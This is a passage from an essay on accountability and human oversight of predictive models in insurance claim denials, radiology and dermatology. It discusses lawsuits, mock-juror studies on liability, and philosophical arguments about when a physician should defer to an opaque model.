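If the target applied to each patient, it would leave employees almost no discretion, since 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If it applied to the average over an employee's caseload, she could give one patient three extra days only by cutting three days from others. Either way, employees could formally decide every case while the model largely determined how much care they approved in total. The documents on pay and discipline therefore matter because they could show whether staff were free to disagree with the model, which the signatures on the denials can't show.

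The 90% figure can't establish how often denials were wrong. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Most appeals against other insurers of this type also succeed. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed about 12% of such insurers' denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals.

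A Senate report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. In the March order, the judge cited this finding to decide which documents the company had to produce, not as proof of what caused the increase. UnitedHealth had brought in naviHealth as well as its software, so the increase could have come from new staff and targets as much as from the predictions.

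As of September 2026, nobody had established in court who made the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota had not certified a class, which the families need before they can sue on behalf of everyone affected. On 1 September, it gave the families until 14 October to disclose their expert witnesses. Under the March order, UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's source code and data, so the families may have to prove what the model did mainly from documents about how people used it.

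In another lawsuit, patients accuse the insurer Cigna of using a system called PxDx that let its doctors sign denials in batches, at about one claim a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients want to represent a class of three million people. If the alleged speed is accurate, it would be hard to argue that the doctors decided anything about individual patients.

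### Blame for the nearest person

In the insurance cases, patients are suing the companies. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the nurses at Duke, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when automated systems fail, blame often falls on a worker instead. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the well-known accidents she examined, along with their press coverage, the human operator took the blame despite having little control over the technology, and the technology's reputation was protected.

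One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve was shut, and they reduced the emergency supply of water. The operators' error is much easier to see than the part played by whoever designed the panel.

On his blog, Memex 1.1, the Observer columnist John Naughton applied Elish's idea to the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. The driver had been looking at her phone, however, so she was not simply a scapegoat. The case could support Elish's argument or count against it, depending on how well anyone could have watched the road for hours in a car that nearly always drove itself.

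Elish chose dramatic accidents, so her work doesn't show how often people assign blame this way. A radiologist also has far more control than a safety driver, who has perhaps two seconds to react. The radiologist can look at the image for as long as her workload allows and reject the software's advice. Researchers can test whether people would still blame her unfairly.

### What mock jurors thought of radiologists

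A team led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University gave 1,334 American adults a written malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The case had five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had also missed the problem. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology software, reports that 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had flagged what she missed. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

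Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* found that participants were more lenient toward the radiologist if the AI had made the same mistake, or if they knew the AI's error rate. A juror who hears only that the software flagged the bleed will wonder how anyone could ignore it. She may be more lenient if she learns that two flags in three are false, as at the middle setting in the invented CT example.

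In the follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient who suffered permanent brain damage because a radiologist had overlooked a bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result in front of her. In the other, she read it first without the result and then again with it. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty to the patient in the first version, compared with 53% in the second, although she made the same error in both.

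These results only partly fit Elish's argument. The radiologist took more blame when she dismissed a correct warning, but she also had more information than a colleague without software, so it may be fair to expect more of her. When the software also failed, which is closer to the accidents Elish describes, it seemed to shield the radiologist from blame, rather than the radiologist shielding it. Jurors in the follow-up judged only the radiologist, so their answers don't show how much they would have blamed the vendor or the hospital.

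Participants in such studies read a short summary alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and know that their verdict will cost somebody money. Many claims also settle before reaching a jury, but a hospital's lawyers might base a settlement on how they expect jurors to react, according to one of the researchers, cited in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

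The safest course for a radiologist would therefore be to report everything the software flags, whether or not she agrees. Albright saw the same incentive among Kentucky's bail judges. In the CT example, that would mean follow-up scans for 95 healthy people in every 1,000. The vendor set the threshold that produced those flags, so it would in effect have decided how cautious the radiologist had to be.

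Always following the software doesn't protect the radiologist either, because she signed the report. If she had spotted a bleed but left it out of her report because the software hadn't marked it, a lawyer could ask why she gave up her own judgement. Neither experiment tested that situation, so there is better evidence that jurors punish radiologists for wrongly overriding the software than for wrongly following it. However, the leniency towards the radiologist who read the scan twice suggests that people want to see an independent opinion.

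### Contesting, recording and sharing the blame

A right to contest a decision helps only those who use it. Most patients who appeal a denial from this type of insurer win, but few appeal. A 91-year-old recovering from a broken leg may not have the energy, and care that resumes after a three-month dispute may come too late. Regulators could make up for this by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. This would also give the first usable estimate of how often the denials were wrong.

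Lawyers often recommend written reasons. PayTechLaw advises banks to document how much weight they gave a score compared with other factors. Such a record could help an applicant contest the decision, but staff could also paste the same standard sentence into every file. To avoid discouraging overrides, a hospital could ask for reasons in a random tenth of all cases, whether or not the expert agreed with the model.

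Spreading liability would give vendors and hospitals more reason to prevent errors that the expert can't. The hospital decides whether she has three minutes or ten for each scan, and the vendor knows which kinds of case its software gets wrong. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software is a product, so an injured patient can claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence. The directive covers physical injury but not a refused loan. The patient may struggle to prove that software is defective if its maker disclosed that many of its flags would be false. And if several parties are liable, each may spend its money on proving that another was at fault.

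Protecting staff who disagree with a model would address the kind of pressure alleged at naviHealth. An employer could promise not to discipline anyone for departing from the model's recommendation in good faith, and a regulator could forbid targets for how often staff agree with it. The drawback is that many overrides are mistakes, as in Angelova's study of bail judges. An organisation can still track the results of overrides across a department and give feedback on them, without punishing an individual whose reasonable override turned out badly.

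### Oversight that nobody can carry out

All of this assumes that a person can usefully oversee the model. Often she can't, because she has no time, no independent information or no idea how the model reached its answer. Critics of oversight rules argue that requiring her approval then does harm, because it lets an organisation use a system that the public would not accept on its own. They say it also gives the organisation a defence under Article 22, since the decision is no longer solely automated. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* similarly notes that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests that human judgement can always prevail, although shared control is much messier in practice.

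The follow-up with mock jurors gives this objection some support. Jurors thought the radiologist was more careful when the scan was read twice. But giving an opinion first did not stop radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment from misusing the model's prediction. A hospital that adopted double reading could therefore face fewer successful lawsuits while missing just as many bleeds.

Defenders of oversight can reply that removing the person would usually be worse, since people can make up for some of a model's errors, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. People can also enforce a promise of human judgement. The Lokken family's case survives because UnitedHealth's documents said that physicians and clinical staff would decide. A company that had openly said an algorithm would decide would have been harder to sue for breach of contract.

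That reply works only if someone can check whether the oversight is real. An insurer could add a few obviously wrong predictions to its reviewers' queue each month, stop any the reviewers missed before they affected a patient, and publish the share that reviewers caught. If they caught 5%, a regulator would have good grounds for treating the system as fully automated, no matter who had signed the decisions.

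## Philosophical arguments: when should an expert defer to a model?

A court can decide who must pay for a missed cancer without deciding what the physician should have believed. Suppose a man comes to her with a dark spot on his cheek. She examines it, asks how long he has had it, and puts the chance of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, at 2%. She would wait and examine it again in three months. A model given only a photograph of the spot puts the chance at 8%. The clinic does a biopsy when the chance is above 5%, so the model recommends one. It gives no reasons, but in tests it made fewer mistakes than physicians with her training.

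The argument for following the model has three premises:

1. The model errs less often than she does on this class of cases.
2. She can't tell which cases it gets wrong.
3. She should follow the policy with fewer expected errors.

If all three premises are true, she should defer to the model. She can follow her own judgement every time, follow the model every time, or choose between them case by case. Premise 2 rules out choosing case by case. Premise 1 implies that following the model is the better of the other two policies, and by premise 3 she should take the better one. She can accept this policy and still expect the model to be wrong about some patients, possibly including this man.

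### Which cases and which mistakes

Whether premise 1 is true depends on which cases belong in the class. The results below are invented and cover 1,000 photographed spots, of which 50 were melanomas.

| | Spots | Model's mistakes | Physicians' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a scar | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Elsewhere | 900 | 50 | 105 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 120 |

The model made a third fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on spots beside scars. If the man's spot lies beside an old scar, premise 1 is true of spots in general but false of spots like his. A narrower class often seems more relevant, but it contains fewer cases. The test might include only four spots beside scars on the cheeks of men over 60, too few to show much. Statistics alone can't identify the right class, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. A physician who picks the class afterwards will nearly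 always find one in which she beats the model, so she needs to have settled beforehand on a reason to expect scars to matter.

The totals also hide the kind of mistake. Suppose the model missed 13 melanomas and recommended 67 unnecessary biopsies, while the physicians missed 12 and recommended 108. The model then missed one more cancer but recommended 41 fewer unnecessary biopsies. Anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is more than 41 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should prefer the physicians, although they made half as many mistakes again. (If the "correct" answers were other physicians' opinions, some of these mistakes may only be disagreements.)

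### Broken legs

Meehl's comparisons mostly favoured formulas over clinicians, but his broken-leg case is the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula could not account for this, because hardly anyone in its data had a broken leg, but anyone can see without data that he will probably stay at home.

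The physician might know such a fact, for example that another hospital took a sample of the same spot last month and found it harmless, but the result hasn't reached the man's file. She should then disregard the model's 8%. Premise 2 is false in this case, because she has a good reason to think the model is wrong about this patient.

The usual reply is that experts treat too many cases as broken-leg exceptions. Suppose the physician knows a decisive fact in ten of the 1,000 cases above, and the model is wrong in all ten. If she overrides it only in those cases, the number of mistakes falls from 80 to 70. But suppose she also overrides it in 40 other cases because something about the patient seems unusual to her, and the model was right in 35 of them. She corrects five more mistakes and adds 35, for a total of 100, which is 20 more than if she had never overridden the model.

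Both sides seem to be partly right. Angelova and colleagues found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm, most did no better than chance, but a few did better than the algorithm.

In a real broken-leg case, the expert knows a fact that the model lacks and that almost anyone would consider decisive. "It doesn't look like melanoma to me" meets neither condition, since the model also has a picture of the spot and a physician's impression of it isn't something almost anyone would consider decisive. An experienced physician's intuition may still be informative. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, point out that doctors can reach a sound conclusion without being able to explain how they reached it.

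Wood and Rebera (2026) go further in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that nobody can turn this kind of judgement into rules, because otherwise developers would probably have built it into the software, and that no system can train on every fact that might matter. The second point is hard to deny, but the first is weaker because a learned system can pick up patterns that nobody has written down. A clinic could test whether its physicians' hunches add anything by recording them and following up the patients, including those who had no biopsy.

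### From a probability to a biopsy

Even if the physician accepts the model's 8%, she still has to decide whether 8% is high enough for a biopsy. Let p be the chance of melanoma, and suppose a missed melanoma is R times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Leaving the spot alone has an expected cost of p × R. A biopsy has an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance that it was unnecessary. The biopsy is therefore the better choice when:

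p > 1 ÷ (1 + R)

The clinic's 5% threshold corresponds to R = 19. An actor who dreads a scar on his face might put R at 9, which raises the threshold to 10%, so he could reasonably refuse the biopsy. A man whose brother died of melanoma might put R at 49 and want a biopsy at any probability above 2%. Neither man has made an error that a more accurate model would correct.

Holm (2023) argues in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that even a perfectly accurate prediction can't settle a treatment decision, because the decision also depends on what matters to the patient. In Holm's example, a treatment would rule out an activity that the patient, Hannah, cares about. Wood and Rebera give a military example, in which a targeting system correctly identifies an enemy combatant but misses a reason not to attack him.

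Premise 3 should therefore refer to expected harm instead of the number of errors. Each patient could enter R into software that does the calculation, but the value judgement would still be the patient's. The revised premise would still not account for how the harm is distributed. If developers trained the model mostly on photographs of light skin, patients with dark skin might suffer most of the harm under the policy with the lowest total.

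A physician who dislikes the model's advice can also use the patient's values as an excuse to reject it, for example by deciding that he would hate a scar. She can guard against this by asking him what he values before she looks at the model's score.

### Replacing reasons or adding to them

If the physician has no decisive fact and accepts the clinic's threshold, she must still decide what to do with her own estimate of 2%. An epistemic authority is a source whose judgement on a question gives others reason to adopt it in place of their own. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski takes "in place of" literally and holds that an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons, a view that *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces to Joseph Raz's pre-emption thesis. Jennifer Lackey and other critics think a person should add the verdict to her other evidence, even if the verdict deserves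 a lot of weight.

These accounts can lead to opposite decisions about the man's cheek. If the model's verdict replaces the physician's, the chance is 8% and she does the biopsy. To add the two opinions, she has to allow for the fact that 5% of such spots are melanomas. If her evidence and the model's are independent, the calculation is:

final odds = her odds × model's odds ÷ usual odds = (2/98 × 8/92) ÷ (5/95) = 0.034

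That is a chance of about 3%, so she leaves the spot alone. But the evidence is unlikely to be independent, because both opinions concern the same spot, and to add them properly she has to know what hers was based on. If her 2% comes entirely from how the spot looks, and the model gets more information from the photograph than she does, the right figure is close to 8%. If it comes from the man's report that the spot hasn't changed in 20 years, 3% may be more accurate.

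*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for replacement, which is that if a source has a reliably better track record than you, any compromise between its view and yours risks lowering your accuracy. This is not true in general. In the chest X-ray experiment, a formula that combined the radiologist's assessment with the model's did better than the model alone, although radiologists who combined the two in their heads gained nothing on average. Lackey's account seems right about what an ideal reasoner would do, but Zagzebski's may be the safer policy for people who combine opinions badly. A clinic could avoid the choice by asking physicians for their own estimates and using a formula to combine them with the model's.

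Lackey's main worry about replacement is that people may defer to a bad authority. Someone who has set aside her own reasons has little basis for noticing that the authority is wrong. If an update caused the model to score ordinary freckles at 40%, a physician who no longer formed her own opinion might do many biopsies before anyone investigated. Lange thinks the danger is greater with models than with people, because models don't show hesitation or self-doubt. That is somewhat less true of models that report probabilities, though these can be overconfident.

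Lange prefers adding, and proposes that users defer to a proven model unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which somebody has tested the model.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or model disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the model plausibly didn't consider.

If none of the conditions holds, she defers, and her own opinion makes no difference to the outcome. Lange's rule is therefore closer to Zagzebski's account than his description suggests. The fourth condition could also apply so often that she rarely defers. A physician who has met the patient always knows something that wasn't in the photograph, and unless she asks how much it matters, she will treat every case as a "broken leg", an exception that justifies overriding the model.

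### Can a model be an authority?

A person can be an authority on skin cancer because she understands it. Models may lack that understanding, and philosophers disagree about whether they need it to be authorities. Rico Hauswald argues that artificial epistemic authorities are possible. As Lange explains this kind of view, an authority must be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, but doesn't need beliefs or an intention to communicate. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI as a source of testimony, classes Hauswald with philosophers who revise concepts made for people so that they fit AI.

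*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that an AI system cannot have genuine expertise. It draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the knower. So on this view, a model's high accuracy does not oblige people to rely on its predictions. IBME's *New Publication*, a University of Zurich summary, adds that AI can have at most a weak kind of authority, and only in certain contexts.

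Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think this debate has conflated two questions. People who compare AI to an expert need only claim that it could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. Majszak and Sartori suggest that a model might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

When a physician is deciding whether to do a biopsy, the model's reliability probably matters more than whether we say it "understands". A thermometer doesn't understand fever, but a sensible nurse trusts its reading over her own guess. Understanding becomes important when a case is unusual. A dermatologist shown a photograph of a tattoo would say it was a tattoo, while a model built to score melanomas might give it a score anyway. So the model's lack of understanding is a reason for the physician to check that the model can handle the case. If it can, the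 lack of understanding is a much weaker reason to doubt its answer.

Another question is how much better the model has to be. Lange uses Christoph Jäger's definition, under which an authority must be in a substantially better position than the person it helps. A model might meet that standard for a medical student but only equal an experienced dermatologist.

### When the model gives no reasons

If a colleague had said 8%, the physician could have asked her why. According to Kudina and de Boer, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens argued in 2020 that clinicians lose this kind of exchange when a model's output contradicts their judgment. Colleagues improve a diagnosis by giving reasons for and against it. If a model's output comes without reasons, a clinician can't judge whether it is credible in this case.

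Some philosophers who study disagreement between equals say she should give both opinions equal weight, while others say she may keep her own. If she averages 2% and 8%, she gets 5%, which is exactly the clinic's threshold, so the average doesn't help her much.

Durán and Jongsma replied in 2021, according to Lange, that trust in a model depends on the reliability of its outputs and doesn't necessarily require transparency. Holm calls a similar position the Validation View, which holds that a clinician may use a model's output if the model has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine sets for drugs and devices. Doctors prescribe some drugs although nobody knows how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective.

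The comparison with drugs is a good one, but many models don't meet the standard set for drugs. Drug trials typically measure whether patients get better, while most tests of models measure only whether predictions match labels. The radiotherapy example showed that an accurate prediction can lead to harmful treatment. Trials such as MASAI come closer to the standard for drugs.

Holm thinks validation is sometimes enough but defends a demand for explanations when doctor and patient decide together. He discusses a case from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch in which a model recommends a double mastectomy for a woman. Her doctor can tell her that the model is very accurate but not why it ranks this treatment above the others, and Holm doubts that this is enough for a shared decision. An 8% score might be enough for a small biopsy. One could object that the woman mainly needs to know her chances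 under each treatment, which a reliable model might provide without an explanation. But she might also want to know whether the model took account of something particular to her, and she can't learn that from its overall accuracy.

An explanation such as a heatmap might show that the centre of the spot influenced the score without showing what about the centre mattered. The physician will tend to assume it was whatever she had noticed herself. Another objection is that such explanations may not reflect how the model works. Holm replies that the ideal gas law is also a simplification, yet it explains how gases behave. But scientists know when the gas law is inaccurate, and explanations of models would need similar testing to deserve the same trust.

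Lim and colleagues argue that models should be transparent for the physician's own sake. An opaque model that is more accurate than she is puts her in a dilemma, they say. If she keeps to her own judgement, she knowingly takes the option that is worse on average. If she defers, she acts against her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, and gives up some of her integrity. They borrow this idea of integrity from Bernard Williams, who argued that moral theories can alienate people from their own convictions.

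The second half of the dilemma seems overstated. Williams was writing about commitments that shape a person's life, and an estimate of 2% for a spot on someone's cheek is hardly that kind of commitment. A physician who follows the model because of its record also has a reason she understands.

Their stronger argument is that she can learn from a transparent model and catch its mistakes. If the model shows that its score depended on sun-damaged skin around the spot, she can look there and may change her mind. If it shows that the score depended on a pen mark in the photograph, she can reject the score. Transparency can thus make premise 2 false by helping her tell which cases the model gets wrong.

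How often this happens is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Lim and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, depending on the kind of explanation and the task, and another in which explanations did not help clinicians who knew little about AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in their larger collection of studies. Some explanations are no use to anyone. In an example Lim and colleagues discuss, a model recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy partly because the patient likes badminton.

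A language model could supply more sensible-sounding reasons for another model's recommendation. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled speaker to justify all her decisions. The speaker can defend the bad decisions as well as the good ones, so his arguments don't help a patient tell them apart.

They present transparency as one benefit to weigh against others, including accuracy. Suppose a transparent model makes 90 mistakes in the 1,000 cases and an opaque one makes 80. The transparent model leads to fewer final mistakes only if its reasons help physicians correct over ten more mistakes than they introduce.

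### The model as a second opinion

Kempt and Nagel propose a procedure in which, as Lim and colleagues describe it, the model provides a second opinion and another physician has to resolve any disagreement between the model and the first physician. The first physician therefore doesn't have to decide how much to trust the model. Kempt and Nagel still prefer a model whose workings the physician can interpret as reasons. Otherwise, they say, the disagreement is "merely decided in favour of one side".

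Whether this improves accuracy depends on the other physician. In the earlier example of an expert and a model with independent errors, both were right in 68 of 100 cases and they disagreed in 29. If another physician picks the right side in 80% of the disagreements, the final decision is right in about 91 cases (68 + 23). If she has the same blind spots as her colleague and picks the right side only half the time, accuracy falls below the model's 85%. She should probably give her opinion before she learns who said what, because otherwise she may simply support her colleague.

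The procedure misses cases in which the physician and the model make the same mistake. It can also take a lot of time. With the invented CT model at its middle setting, even a perfect radiologist would disagree with the model on one scan in ten. For the man with the spot, a small biopsy may well be quicker than finding another dermatologist.

Kudina and de Boer describe a more elaborate version in South Korean hospitals, where teams of at least five doctors compared a model's suggestions for cancer treatment with their own. The model's output was shown on a large screen, and junior doctors could debate both it and their seniors' opinions. That seems worth the doctors' time for a choice between cancer treatments, but no clinic could do it for every mole.

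### What the physician is asked to judge

Deference, addition and second opinions all treat 2% and 8% as answers to the same question. Kudina and de Boer think this leaves out much of what happens in a diagnosis. They draw on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that nobody interprets anything without prior expectations. A physician begins with expectations about the patient and revises them as she combines his symptoms, his story, her examination and the test results. Interpretation starts from bias in this sense, and nobody can remove all of it. Kudina and de Boer therefore criticise Grote and Berens for treating expertise as a series of steps that a clinician could set out as an argument.

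Using a model in this process affects what the physician is trying to find out. The man may have come because he has felt tired for months, and mentioned the spot only in passing. Once 8% appears on the screen, the visit becomes about melanoma. She might be right to do the biopsy but never ask about the tiredness or examine a more dangerous spot on his back that nobody photographed. A test of the model's accuracy on photographed spots would count this visit as a success.

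A model can also lead physicians to ask better questions. In a study that Kudina and de Boer discuss, researchers found that a model identified pigmented actinic keratoses, which are skin lesions caused by sunlight, partly from damage to the surrounding skin. Doctors had tended to look only at the lesion. When the researchers taught medical trainees to look at the skin around it, the trainees' accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The trainees benefited from the model without having to defer to it, by learning something that its developers could check.

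Kudina and de Boer conclude that doctors should treat a model as a partner in dialogue that is as biased as they are. This advice is useful for deciding what to examine, but it is a poor guide to how much to believe, because two sources can both be biased and still differ greatly in accuracy. A doctor who treated them as equals would ignore the evidence in premise 1.

They also worry about the patient's part in the diagnosis. Models use quantifiable data, so the patient's own account may get less attention unless he insists on it, which not every patient can do. The physician could reduce this risk by hearing why he came and examining the rest of his skin before she looks at the model's score.
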